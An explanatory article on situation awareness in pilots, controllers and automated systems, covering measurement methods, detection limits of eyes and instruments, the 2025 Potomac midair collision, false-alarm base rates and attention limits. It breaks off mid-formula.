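# Situation awareness in people and automated systems as tasks grow more complex

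## Situation awareness, task complexity and how each is measured

A person has situation awareness when they perceive what matters around them, understand what it means and predict what will happen next. The idea comes from aviation, and researchers have since applied it to many other kinds of work. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness*, Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) counted 2,860 empirical studies, with more on driving (600) and health care (572) than on aviation (428).

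Machines now do part of this work. Radar software tracks aircraft and warns of collisions, autopilots fly, and driverless cars navigate traffic. It is hard to assess the common claim that a machine's advantage in awareness over a person grows as situations get more complex, because "awareness" and "complex" each cover several things, and a machine can be better than a person on one and worse on another. The usual argument for the claim is that a computer can follow a hundred aircraft about as easily as two.

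### Endsley's three levels

Most researchers define situation awareness as the engineer Mica Endsley did in 1988, with three levels: perception of the elements in the surroundings, comprehension of their meaning, and projection of their state into the near future.

Suppose one of the pumps that move fuel between an aircraft's tanks stops. Perception is seeing the pump's light go out. Comprehension is understanding that the left tank is now draining, which requires the pilot to combine the light with the state of the other pumps and a memory of how pumps and tanks connect. Projection is estimating that the tank will fall below its safe limit in about half a minute, so the pilot can decide whether to deal with it now or answer the radio first. A pilot can see the light but assume that another pump has taken over, or understand the problem but misjudge the time.

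The elements of a situation depend on the job. *Situational awareness (SA)*, a guide for aviation workers from the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand, lists location, weather, terrain and the aircraft's energy among the elements for a pilot, and positions, flight plans and possible conflicts (pairs of aircraft predicted to come closer than the permitted minimum distance) among those for a controller. The guide attributes failures of comprehension to a flawed mental model. A mental model is the picture of how things work that a person builds from experience and checks against what they see.

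The scheme has had critics from early on, and *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, sets out several of their objections. Some think the sequence of levels is too tidy. In 1995, Smith and Hancock instead described a loop in which expectations direct where a person looks, and what the person sees then revises those expectations. Endsley's model also gives expectations a part in directing attention, so this dispute is partly about emphasis. Sarter and Woods called situation awareness "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Others object to placing awareness inside one person's head, because in a real cockpit it seems to lie in the exchange of information between two pilots and their instruments.

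Explanations based on lost awareness can also be circular. An investigator may infer from a pilot's wrong action that the pilot had lost awareness, and then use that loss of awareness to explain the action. Measuring what the pilot knew separately from what the pilot did avoids this problem.

### Asking people what they know

Endsley's method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), requires a simulator. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the displays and asks about the situation at that instant. The operator's answers can then be checked against the simulator's data.

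Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, used a freeze test of this kind (the Endsley here is Tristan, not Mica). Thirty-one volunteers worked through a 24-minute set of cockpit tasks that NASA designed for people who are not pilots. The tasks froze twelve times, at intervals of one and a half to two and a half minutes. At each freeze the volunteers answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level, drawn at random from a bank of 91. The fuel questions were much like the example above: "Is this pump on?", "Is the level in this tank rising?" and "Will the tank fall below its lower limit in the next 30 seconds?" A person who knows nothing will still get about half the answers right, so the useful part of the scale is the upper half.

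Because a real flight cannot be frozen, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) asks questions one at a time while the operator works, with the displays still visible. The operator can look up the answer, so response time matters as well as the answer itself. Someone who already knows the answer, or knows where to look, replies sooner. The operator may also put off a question until a better moment, so the method tends to sample calm moments and miss the busy ones, which are the ones of interest in studying complexity.

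*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared SAGAT and SPAM. SAGAT detected the difference that the experimenters expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that followed the method as designed, compared with 64% for SPAM. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM questions harmed performance or added to workload (the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up), while none of 11 found such harm from SAGAT. These results call for some caution because Endsley invented SAGAT, and because a measure may have missed a difference that the experimenters were wrong to expect. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) also raises the longstanding worry that freezing the exercise and blanking the screens turns it into a memory test, but Endsley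 found no link between SAGAT scores and working memory.

The easiest method is to have people rate themselves. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate after the task how much attention the situation demanded (D), how much attention they had available for it (S), and how well they understood it (U). The combined score is U − (D − S).

Most studies that compared SART with probe questions found no significant correlation between them. This is partly because the SART formula takes points away from people who found the task demanding, whatever they knew. A deeper problem is that people can't grade their own awareness without knowing what they missed. A pilot who never saw the pump light go out has no reason to give themselves a lower score. Nguyen and colleagues describe how this happens in an accident. The pilot's mental model drifts away from reality without the pilot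 noticing, the pilot fits each new event into the wrong model, and everything seems fine until something happens that doesn't fit. People also tend to rate their awareness as good when their trial went well, which hides gaps in what they knew. In one study in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, people answered factual questions and said how sure they were of their answers. Their SART scores went up with confidence and down with accuracy.

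Body signals might one day replace the questions. Smith and colleagues fitted their volunteers with six kinds of sensor, including eye trackers and electrodes for brain activity, and tried to predict the freeze-test scores from the readings. On trials not used to build it, their statistical model predicted about 36% of the variation in total scores. It predicted 26% of the variation in projection scores, 14% in perception scores and none in comprehension scores. The readings therefore gave some warning of low awareness, but did not show whether a person had understood what they saw.

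On average, situation awareness is less closely related to performance than one might suppose. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) pooled 678 results from 77 papers and found a mean correlation of 0.26, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in performance. Single results could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60. Endsley's review was more favourable, but its analysis of this link included only positive, statistically significant correlations, which made a favourable result almost inevitable. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (Yuan, Zhao and Jia, 2026), a newer pooling of 87 studies, describes the link as "moderate".

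Awareness and performance can be only weakly linked, because an expert can get through on habit with a poor picture of what is going on, and a beginner can see trouble coming but lack the skill to stop it. So if a computer keeps aircraft apart better than a controller does, that doesn't show it has better awareness, because it may just be quicker.

### What it means for a machine to be aware

When researchers in this field say that a machine has situation awareness, they are describing what it can do, and they imply nothing about whether it has experiences. (The term also refers to a language model's knowledge of its own circumstances, which is a different subject.) A machine has situation awareness to the extent that it has current data on what matters, can work out what the data mean for the task, and can predict what comes next. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report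 by an expert committee in the United States, says that a machine working alongside people should also track the state of its human partners and its own limits, so that it can call for help in time. The committee calls a machine's tracking of its own limits "self-awareness" and adds that this does not mean consciousness.

A machine's situation awareness could be tested with probe questions, as a person's is. Gonzalez and colleagues considered using SAGAT to score the awareness of their computer model of a human operator. However, a program connected directly to the simulator can read the true state of every pump and score 100% without having perceived anything, so a fair test must make it rely on sensors, with their noise and gaps. The comparison with people also depends on which questions are asked. A fuel computer will answer every question about fuel and none about smoke in the cabin,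 so it could score higher or lower than the pilot depending on what the test covers.

### Three kinds of complexity

"Complexity" can mean at least three different things here. One is volume, the number of elements that interact. An air traffic controller with eight aircraft has 28 pairs that might come into conflict, and one with twenty aircraft has 190, but a person can attend to only a few things at a time.

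A task's tempo is higher when there is less time to do it. Two airliners approaching each other head-on at a combined 900 knots cover 15 nautical miles in one minute, so the problem is high-tempo even if no other aircraft are in the sky.

Novelty is how far events depart from what a person trained for or a designer planned for. If a fuel line splits, for example, the tank drains even though every pump is running. The pilot's mental model of pumps and tanks then leads to the wrong answer, as does a fuel computer's program if it covers only pumps.

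Novelty is harder to measure than the other two. An experimenter can count aircraft and compare the time available with the time a response takes, but novelty has no such unit because it depends on who is facing the event. Snow is new to a driverless car tested only in a desert city, but ordinary to a driver from Minnesota. A one-in-a-million fault may be new to every pilot even though an engineer foresaw it and included it as a case in the software.

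Studies still often measure complexity with a single number. Air traffic researchers have built scores that add up the number of aircraft, their turns, their climbs and their closeness, with weights fitted to controllers' ratings of difficulty. Other studies use workload as a proxy for complexity. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, had people operate unmanned vehicles on an inspection task and found that awareness fell by roughly 20% as workload rose. This result does not carry over to machines, because workload depends on the operator (the same traffic loads a trainee more than a veteran) and a computer has no close equivalent.

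Even a careful experiment can mix different kinds of complexity. In the study by Smith and colleagues, each trial lasted about two minutes and contained either nine or eighteen main events. The trials with eighteen events therefore also allowed less time for each one, and a drop in scores would not show whether the number of events or the shorter time caused it.

Suppose a machine handles volume very well but novelty badly. It would outperform a person in a test whose "complex" scenarios mostly add aircraft, and do worse than the person if they mostly add unfamiliar failures. A mixture of the two could show no difference. All three results would be correct, but they would seem to contradict each other if complexity were measured on a single scale.

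### Dividing the work between people and machines

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that automation can take over any of four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. In the fuel example, a sensor reads the level in the tank (acquisition) and a computer works out when the level will reach the limit (analysis). The computer might then choose a pump to switch on (decision) and might also switch it on (action). The machine can do none, some or all of the work at each stage, and the degree of automation is how much of the whole task it does.

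Acquisition and analysis roughly match Endsley's three levels. Decision and action go beyond awareness, and a system can be strong in one half and weak in the other. A simple autopilot acts with almost no awareness of anything except altitude and heading, while a good collision warning may have plenty of awareness and no power to act. The four stages are useful for classifying what machines do, but Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex plants, agree with David Kaber that such models may not describe how operators in complex systems really behave.

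The best-known attempt to decide which tasks should go to people and which to machines dates from 1951. In a report on air navigation and traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues compared people with the machines of the day in eleven statements.

| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast to control signals, and applying great force smoothly |
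| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Highly complex operations, in the sense of many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

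Some of this list is out of date. No one would now say that people are better than machines at storing large amounts of information, and machines have become very good at recognising patterns of light and sound. The last entry on the machines' side shows that the popular claim that machines handle complexity better than people was already in print in 1951, but "complex" there means only volume. The machines' side also includes speed of response, or tempo. Fitts and his colleagues credited people with improvisation and judgement, which novel situations require.

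The list later got the nickname MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which traces the name, also finds the exercise lopsided, because from the beginning part of the aim was to make people perform as reliably as the machines beside them, through training, design and automation.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, go further and reject the method. In their view, automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, but a list of this kind treats work as a fixed set of tasks that one can hand over one by one without affecting the rest. If a computer takes over the pumps, the pilot gains the new task of watching the computer and knowing when it has gone wrong, and loses the practice that would help. The result is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who must take over from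 a machine have poorer awareness and respond more slowly. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and machines get along together.

De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the Fitts list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. Researchers were still citing the list after sixty years of criticism and many proposed replacements. De Winter and Dodou argue that it has lasted because, treated as a scientific theory, it does well by the usual standards, such as plausibility, simplicity and breadth of application. More recently, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, studied the list in the laboratory, using a task in which a person and a robot share control of position and force.

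The two sides are partly answering different questions. A Fitts-style comparison is the way to find out whether a computer notices a failed pump sooner than a pilot does. Dekker and Woods are right that the result does not show how well the pilot and the computer will perform together. Researchers have to measure that joint performance directly, including when the computer is wrong.

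## What people and instruments can detect

Understanding a situation starts with detecting the relevant facts, by eye or by sensor. A pilot's oldest method of avoiding other aircraft is to look out of the window, usually called "see and avoid". US rules still require every pilot to do this whenever the weather allows, even under air traffic control. Radar, transponders and satellite positioning now do much of the same job by radio. They are faster and more thorough than the eye but, unlike the eye, they depend on the other aircraft's equipment.

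### Why see and avoid is weak

The eye sees sharply only in a small patch at the centre of the gaze. Five degrees away, about three fingers' width at arm's length, vision in daylight is only a quarter as sharp, as Hobbs reports in *Limitations of the See-and-Avoid Principle* (1991), a research review for Australia's air accident investigators. A pilot therefore searches the sky in jumps, pausing after each, and sees almost nothing during the jumps. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends jumps of ten degrees or less and allows about a second per pause. At that rate, searching a strip of sky 180 degrees wide and 30 degrees high takes 54 seconds. Real searches are less complete, and pilots also have instruments to read. In one US study that Hobbs cites, private pilots spent about half their time looking outside.

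A cockpit window post wider than the distance between a pilot's eyes blocks some of the sky completely and leaves other parts visible to only one eye. Each eye has a blind spot, which the other eye normally covers, but a post can block the other eye's view. At 200 metres, the blind spot is large enough to hide a small plane. Posts and dirty windscreens also tend to make the eyes focus too close, which blurs distant objects.

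The geometry of a collision also makes the other aircraft harder to notice. Suppose two aircraft are flying straight towards a collision at constant speeds. Their distances from the collision point shrink in proportion, so the triangle between the two aircraft and that point keeps its shape, and each pilot sees the other aircraft at a fixed place in the window. Pilots usually first pick up traffic in the corner of the eye, which is good at noticing movement and poor at detail, so aircraft that drift across the window and will miss attract more attention than one on a collision course.

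The approaching aircraft also looks small until very late, because its apparent size only doubles each time the distance halves. Hobbs gives the example of a light aircraft and a military jet closing at 600 knots. Three seconds before impact, the oncoming aircraft appears half a degree wide, about the width of the full moon. It reaches two degrees three-quarters of a second before impact.

### From detection range to seconds left

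The time left after a sighting, in seconds, is the distance in nautical miles divided by the closing speed in knots, multiplied by 3,600. According to an FAA circular, a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds, not counting time spent searching. The pilot takes about one second to recognise an aircraft, five to realise that it is on a collision course and four to decide what to do. Most of the rest is spent waiting for the aircraft to respond to the controls.

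Test flights suggest that most pilots who get no warning spot a conflicting aircraft only when it is within one or two miles. The margins for a sighting at 1.5 nautical miles are as follows.

| Closing speed | Seconds left | Margin after 12.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 120 knots | 45 | 32.5 |
| 200 knots | 27 | 14.5 |
| 400 knots | 13.5 | 1 |
| 600 knots | 9 | 3.5 too few |

High closing speed alone can make see and avoid unreliable. Graham and Orr estimated in 1970 that it prevents 97% of possible collisions at closing speeds between 101 and 199 knots, but only 47% above 400 knots.

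The table is optimistic for low closing speeds, because it assumes that the pilot sees the other aircraft at 1.5 miles. John Andrews, who ran the best-known flight tests of visual search, used his data to model the chance of a sighting. In his model, for a closing speed of 120 knots in daylight, the chance does not reach 85% until 12 seconds before the collision, which is slightly too late.

In one of Andrews's tests, 24 private and other non-airline pilots flew a Beech Bonanza, a light single-engined aircraft, across country. They believed the study was about managing workload, and one of their tasks was to call out any traffic they saw. Nobody told them that a Cessna 421 would intercept them several times on a near-collision course. The interceptions came in level cruise, when the pilots had little else to do, and conditions were about as favourable as they get for pilots who have not been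 warned of traffic. They saw the Cessna in only 36 of 64 encounters (56%), though with a sample this small the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

Andrews also ran trials in which the pilots received traffic alerts, and Hobbs reports that this made the search eight times as effective. With an alert, the pilot still has to find the aircraft but doesn't have to search the whole sky. If "eight times as effective" means eight times the chance of a sighting in each second of looking, a pilot with a 10% chance of finding the target unaided would have a 57% chance with an alert (1 − 0.9⁸).

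### How the instruments sense traffic

The simplest radar sends a radio pulse and measures the echo from the aircraft's body. The delay gives the distance, and the antenna's direction gives the bearing. Controllers rely more on a second kind, in which the ground station sends a query and a radio on the aircraft, called a transponder, replies with an identity code and usually an altitude. Both kinds need a clear line of sight, and the picture updates only once per turn of the antenna, which was every 4.7 seconds in the radar data from the Washington collision described below.

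The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) puts the querying equipment on the aircraft. It measures how long nearby transponders take to reply, which gives the range, and reads their altitude from the reply. It measures bearing too roughly to work out which way the other aircraft is heading, so the cockpit display shows a symmetrical symbol and the pilot has to watch it for a while to see where it is going. TCAS II, the version on airliners, gives two levels of alert. A traffic advisory is a spoken "Traffic, traffic" that prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory is an instruction to climb, descend or level off, which the two aircraft coordinate by radio if both carry the system. (How well pilots follow these instructions is a separate matter.)

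With Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), each aircraft finds its own position by GPS and broadcasts it, along with its altitude and speed, at least once a second. Broadcasting is called "ADS-B Out" and receiving is called "ADS-B In". A receiver can show each aircraft as an arrow pointing where it is going, and can announce where to look. Since 2020 the United States has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace, but as of January 2026 it did not require ADS-B In.

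ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, combines the two methods and uses a probabilistic model to assess which encounters are dangerous. It also checks the broadcast positions against its own transponder queries and can fall back on the queries if the broadcast is wrong. In FAA simulation studies, it improved safety by 20% and produced 65% fewer alerts compared with TCAS. The standard for the airliner version dates from 2018, but no such system was in operation when the investigators of the Washington collision reported in January 2026.

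| Method | What the other aircraft must carry | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's eyes | Nothing | Slow search, blocked views, small and motionless targets |
| Radar echo | Nothing | Clutter, usually no altitude |
| Transponder radar | Transponder | Terrain, seconds between updates |
| TCAS II | Transponder (reporting altitude, for instructions) | Rough bearing, limited alerts near the ground |
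| ADS-B In | ADS-B Out, or a transponder where ground stations relay its position | Wrong or missing broadcasts |
| ACAS X | Transponder; ADS-B Out alone gives traffic advisories only | Same low-altitude limits as TCAS II |

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet, American Airlines flight 5342, collided over the Potomac River in Washington, half a mile from the airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what each crew could see and what their instruments showed.

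The helicopter crew was flying south along the river wearing night vision goggles. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told them of a jet at 1,200 feet near a bridge to the south, circling to land on runway 33, but poor radio reception kept them from hearing the word "circling". The instructor pilot replied almost at once that he had the traffic in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye. The jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five aircraft approaching in the dark, and each was only a point of light through the goggles. The NTSB thinks he probably picked the wrong aircraft or answered from habit. Nearly all traffic from the south lands straight ahead on runway 1, and only 5–7% of those arrivals had used runway 33 in the previous year. For the last half-minute, the jet was to the left of the goggles' 40-degree field of view, so he would have had to turn his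 head to find it.

The helicopter stayed in the lower right corner of the jet captain's windscreen for almost three minutes, as expected on a collision course. For most of that time it spanned less than one degree and appeared against the lights of the city. About ten seconds before impact, it appeared against the dark river instead. The jet's pilots pulled up sharply about one second before impact, and the helicopter crew apparently never saw the jet.

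The controller had both the helicopter and the jet on radar. He was handling about a dozen aircraft because the tower had combined the helicopter and airplane positions, and the NTSB found that this workload had reduced his situation awareness. When his conflict alert went off, he asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, without saying where it was. He then told them to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction.

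The NTSB also worked out what other equipment would have shown. The table puts these simulated warnings among the real events.

| Seconds before impact | Event | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | ADS-B In alert in the jet, with position and distance | No, not fitted |
| 48 | Alert on the helicopter crew's tablets | Possibly on screen, but inaudible through their helmets |
| 35 | Second ADS-B In alert in the jet | No, not fitted |
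| 27 | ACAS X traffic advisory in the jet | No, not fitted |
| 26 | Conflict alert in the control tower | Yes |
| 19 | TCAS traffic advisory in the jet | Yes |
| 1 | Jet's pilots react | Yes |

The jet's pilots received the traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision. To leave the standard 12.5 seconds for avoiding the helicopter, they had to find it within about 6.5 seconds. They were turning onto final approach by hand in gusty wind, and they had been trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The NTSB had two crews from the same airline fly the approach in a simulator and receive the advisory at the same point. One captain looked ahead and saw only the river. He then looked to the right, but said he did so because he knew how the accident had happened. The other crew drifted too high while searching and gave up the landing.

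TCAS never gave the jet's pilots an instruction to climb, because the system blocks all resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground during descent. Below 400 feet it also silences the spoken traffic advisory, and the jet was at 448 feet when the advisory sounded. Early versions of TCAS gave landing aircraft instructions to avoid planes waiting on the ground, so designers blocked the instructions near airports. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which removes much of the problem, but the height limits stayed the same.

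MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with lower altitude limits, running each version at least 100 times with different sensor errors. Allowing TCAS instructions down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near-collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) by more than 65%, and the same change to ACAS X cut it by more than 90%. Under its current limits, ACAS X would have given no instruction either. The simulated pilots always obeyed within five seconds. Because the runs cover only this encounter, they do not measure how many unnecessary instructions the lower limit would cause on ordinary landings. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate the change before requiring it.

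The accident is good evidence that machines are better than people at detection. Every instrument in the table, fitted or not, picked up or would have picked up the other aircraft well before either crew did. But the warnings that did sound came late and carried little information, and people had to do the rest by eye. The NTSB mainly blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route so close to a landing path, and the air traffic system for relying too much on visual separation. It put less blame on the pilots and the controller.

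### Faulty sensors, silent targets and clutter

Instruments can give wrong readings even when nothing is broken. The maximum altitude on the helicopter's route was 200 feet, and the collision happened at 278 feet. The crew's pressure altimeters probably read about 100 feet too low, which would have shown the helicopter below the limit. Several allowable errors had added up, from tolerances inside the instrument, air from the rotor, and equipment mounted on the helicopter's sides. Altimeters in three other helicopters of the same model also read low in tests. A radar altimeter, which bounces radio waves off the surface, was on the same panel and was measuring the height over the river almost exactly.

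The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how much harm one faulty sensor can do when an automated system acts on its readings. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX has a small vane on each side of the nose that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls. An automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down when the measured angle was too large, but it used only one vane on each flight. Indonesian investigators found that the vane on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high. On the Ethiopian aircraft, one vane's reading jumped to about 75 degrees soon after take-off, while the other stayed near 15. In both cases, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was not stalling.

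In both 737 MAX crashes, one of the plane's two angle-of-attack vanes was reading correctly. Boeing's later fix compares the vanes and disables MCAS when they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. With two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but can't tell which sensor is right, so many critical systems use three and take the majority.

TCAS also depends on the other aircraft's cooperation. If that aircraft's transponder is missing or switched off, TCAS offers no protection, and ACAS X offers only traffic advisories, provided that the aircraft broadcasts ADS-B. Birds, balloons and many small drones have neither a transponder nor ADS-B. Cooperation can also fail without anyone noticing. The NTSB found that eight of the 25 helicopters in the Army battalion had no recent record of broadcasting ADS-B, mostly because of a wrong setting. This made no difference to the accident, since the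 jet had no ADS-B receiver and radar was tracking the helicopter anyway. Pilots' eyes and cameras don't need the target to transmit anything, though recognising what is in a camera's picture is a harder problem.

Radar can also detect aircraft without their cooperation, but it picks up echoes from hills, rain and birds too. A filter usually removes echoes that show little movement towards or away from the antenna, but it can also remove an aircraft flying across the beam. People have almost the opposite weakness, since they easily notice things that cross their view and miss those that come straight at them. Radar and eyesight are therefore worth using together, as long as someone is free to look.

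### Why most alerts are false

Any detector, human or machine, needs a threshold for how much evidence should trigger an alert. Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar work in the 1940s and 1950s, sorts the results into four kinds. When there is a real conflict, the detector either catches it (a hit) or doesn't (a miss). When there is none, it either raises a false alarm or correctly gives no alert. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms. The height limit in TCAS reflects this tradeoff. Its designers avoided many false alarms near runways and accepted that the system would miss a rare real conflict there.

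When real conflicts are rare, even an accurate detector gives mostly false alerts. Suppose one case in 1,000 is a real conflict, and the detector catches 99% of conflicts but raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless cases. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are real conflicts, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises false alarms in 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless cases. Only 99 of the 5,094 alerts, or about 2%, are real.

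Catching the last 1% of conflicts would barely change this figure, because nearly all the alerts come from harmless cases. A stricter threshold would change it, but the detector would miss more conflicts. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for conflicts and one for harmless cases, as textbooks usually assume, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would make about 45% of alerts real but raise the share of missed conflicts from 1% to 19%.

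A better solution is to add information. If the system had a second, independent sensor of the same quality and gave an alert only when both agreed, it would still catch 98% of conflicts, and 28% of its alerts would be real. But independence is hard to achieve. For example, sensors that measure only distance can all falsely indicate a conflict when two aircraft pass close together on diverging paths.

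When traffic grows from eight aircraft to twenty, the number of pairs increases almost sevenfold. If the rate of false alerts per pair stays the same, the number of false alerts increases by the same factor. The machine would be just as accurate, but a person would have more alerts to sort through, and too many alerts is itself a problem.

Measurements from real control rooms show the same pattern as the worked example, but less extreme. Allendoerfer and colleagues (2007), whose study the NTSB cites, analysed 607 conflict alerts from 17 terminal facilities, which handle traffic around airports, and five centres that handle en route traffic. Controllers in the terminal facilities did not respond to 44% of the alerts. Across the whole study, when controllers did act, they had done so before the alert 67% of the time. The NTSB gives an estimate that 81–87% of conflict alerts are nuisance alerts,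 but no separate figure for terminal facilities.

A nuisance alert differs slightly from a false alarm. The software may have correctly applied its rule to two aircraft that were close, but the controller already knew about them or the situation was resolving itself. The 81–87% is a share of alerts, so it can't be compared with the 5% in the example, which is a share of harmless cases. Calculating a comparable rate would require counting the harmless encounters that triggered no alert.

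Controllers were apparently right to ignore the alerts they ignored, because no errors followed. The habit is usually reasonable, but it is dangerous when an alert is real. In the half-hour before the Washington collision, the conflict alert was audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions. The last alert had the same sound and flashing letters as the others, because the system uses them whether aircraft are merely close or about to collide. The controller responded to it in about six seconds, after finishing with another helicopter. The NTSB has asked the FAA to make the alerts show how severe a conflict is.

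## How many things can be watched at once

The controller in the Washington collision had both aircraft on his radar, but data on a screen are useful only if someone attends to them. A machine can track far more at once than a person can, though it also has limits.

### Following several moving objects

In 1988 the psychologists Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm published an experiment in which volunteers watched identical shapes move around a screen. A few shapes flashed at the start to mark them as targets. After that all the shapes looked the same, so volunteers had to keep following the targets to know which they were. *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing* describes how Pylyshyn and Storm made targets flash again during the movement and counted how many flashes people missed. Many later versions of the experiment instead stop the movement and ask whether a particular shape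 was a target. People can usually follow about four targets at once.

The number of moving objects a person can track depends on how fast they move, although early researchers took four to be a fixed limit. Alvarez and Franconeri tested people with one to eight targets and, for each number, looked for the highest speed at which accuracy stayed at a set level. According to *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation*, people can follow eight or nine slow objects but perhaps only one very fast one. *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits* summarises a dispute about why. Some researchers think speed itself makes tracking harder. Others point out that fast objects pass close to each other more often, and every close pass is a chance to mix them up. On either account, the number of objects and their speed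 draw on the same limited attention, so a person facing more of one can handle less of the other.

Grouping objects helps people watch more of them at once. Alzahabi and Cain (2021), in *Ensemble perception during multiple-object tracking*, found that people can follow about four groups, regardless of how many objects each contains, but do worse when a group spreads out or its members stop moving together. An air traffic controller may be able to treat a line of aircraft approaching one runway as a single group.

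Tracking also depends on working memory, the small store of information that a person is using at the moment. George Miller estimated in 1956 that it holds about seven items, and Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that it holds about four when people can't group or rehearse them. But an air traffic controller can handle more than four aircraft, because the radar screen labels each one and shows its altitude. The controller can forget an aircraft for a while, as long as they look at it again soon enough.

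### Senders's model of looking

John Senders, who studied how people work with machines, calculated how soon is soon enough. In experiments in the 1950s and 1960s, he had people watch a panel of dials with wandering pointers and press a button when any pointer crossed a limit. Each pointer had a different bandwidth, W, which is the highest frequency in its movement, measured in hertz (cycles per second). A result from communications engineering, the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, shows that reconstructing a signal takes at least 2W samples per second. If each look lasts D seconds, a dial takes up a share 2W × D of the person's time. The total demand is the sum of these shares:

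T = 2W₁D₁ + 2W₂D₂ + 2W₃D₃ + …

When T is above 1, the person can't keep up.

If every signal has a bandwidth of 0.1 Hz and every look takes 0.4 seconds, each signal needs a look every five seconds, which takes up 2 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 8% of the person's time. Twelve signals take 96%, and thirteen would take 104%. If the signals move twice as fast, six take 96%.

*On Senders's Models of Visual Sampling Behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020) reviews how well this works. In Senders's test with four dials, five people looked at each dial about 2.44W times per second, slightly more than the theorem requires. With six dials, they looked less often than it requires, as did 86 people in a modern replication with eye trackers. The table uses the line fitted to the replication's results.

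| Bandwidth of dial (Hz) | Looks needed per minute | Looks made per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.12 | 14 | 17 |
| 0.20 | 24 | 20 |
| 0.32 | 38 | 24 |
| 0.48 | 58 | 30 |

People looked at the slow dials more often than necessary and at the fastest dial only about half as often as they should have. The six bandwidths add up to 1.2 Hz, the same as twelve signals of 0.1 Hz, so people would just have time for the task if each look took 0.4 seconds. But they looked longer at the faster dials, and with the look lengths measured in the replication, looking often enough at every dial would take about 125% of the available time.

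Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, gave 33 students six dials with the same bandwidths. Crossings occurred about once per second, and the students caught 47% of them by pressing the key within half a second. In half of the trials, the screen showed only the area around where the student was looking. The students then caught 31% of crossings and favoured the fast dials much less. People apparently decide where to look partly by noticing movement in the corner of the eye, a cue that an aircraft on a collision course does not give.

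Senders called his model of a person who samples at fixed intervals "simple and unrealistic". He compared the real task to reading beside a swimming pool while a baby crawls on the grass. A sensible parent looks up sooner if the baby was near the edge or heading towards it at the last look. The replication confirmed that people also look more at pointers that are near the limit or moving quickly. Someone who samples this way may need fewer looks than the formula requires, but the formula also allows no time for thinking or acting. A demand of 1 is therefore best used as a rough warning level.

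The sampling theorem applies to machines too. The radar in the Washington case updated every 4.7 seconds, so it would lose detail in any movement with a bandwidth above about 0.1 Hz. But each turn of the antenna covers every aircraft in range, so the radar observes each one just as often when traffic increases, while a person has to look at each one less often. This is probably the best argument that a machine's advantage grows with the number of things to watch.

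### Checking pairs of aircraft

With n aircraft there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict, so 18 aircraft make 153 pairs, 36 make 630 and 54 make 1,431. Three times the traffic makes more than nine times the pairs. At one second per pair, a person would need 24 minutes to check all the pairs among 54 aircraft, and by then the answers would be out of date. Controllers don't work this way. They rule out most pairs at a glance because the aircraft are at different altitudes or flying apart. (How well this holds up as traffic rises is a matter for experiments with controllers.)

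A computer can simply check every pair. In the basic method, it subtracts one aircraft's position and velocity from the other's to get the relative position r and relative velocity v. If neither aircraft turns or changes speed, they are closest at time

t = −(r · v) / (v · v)

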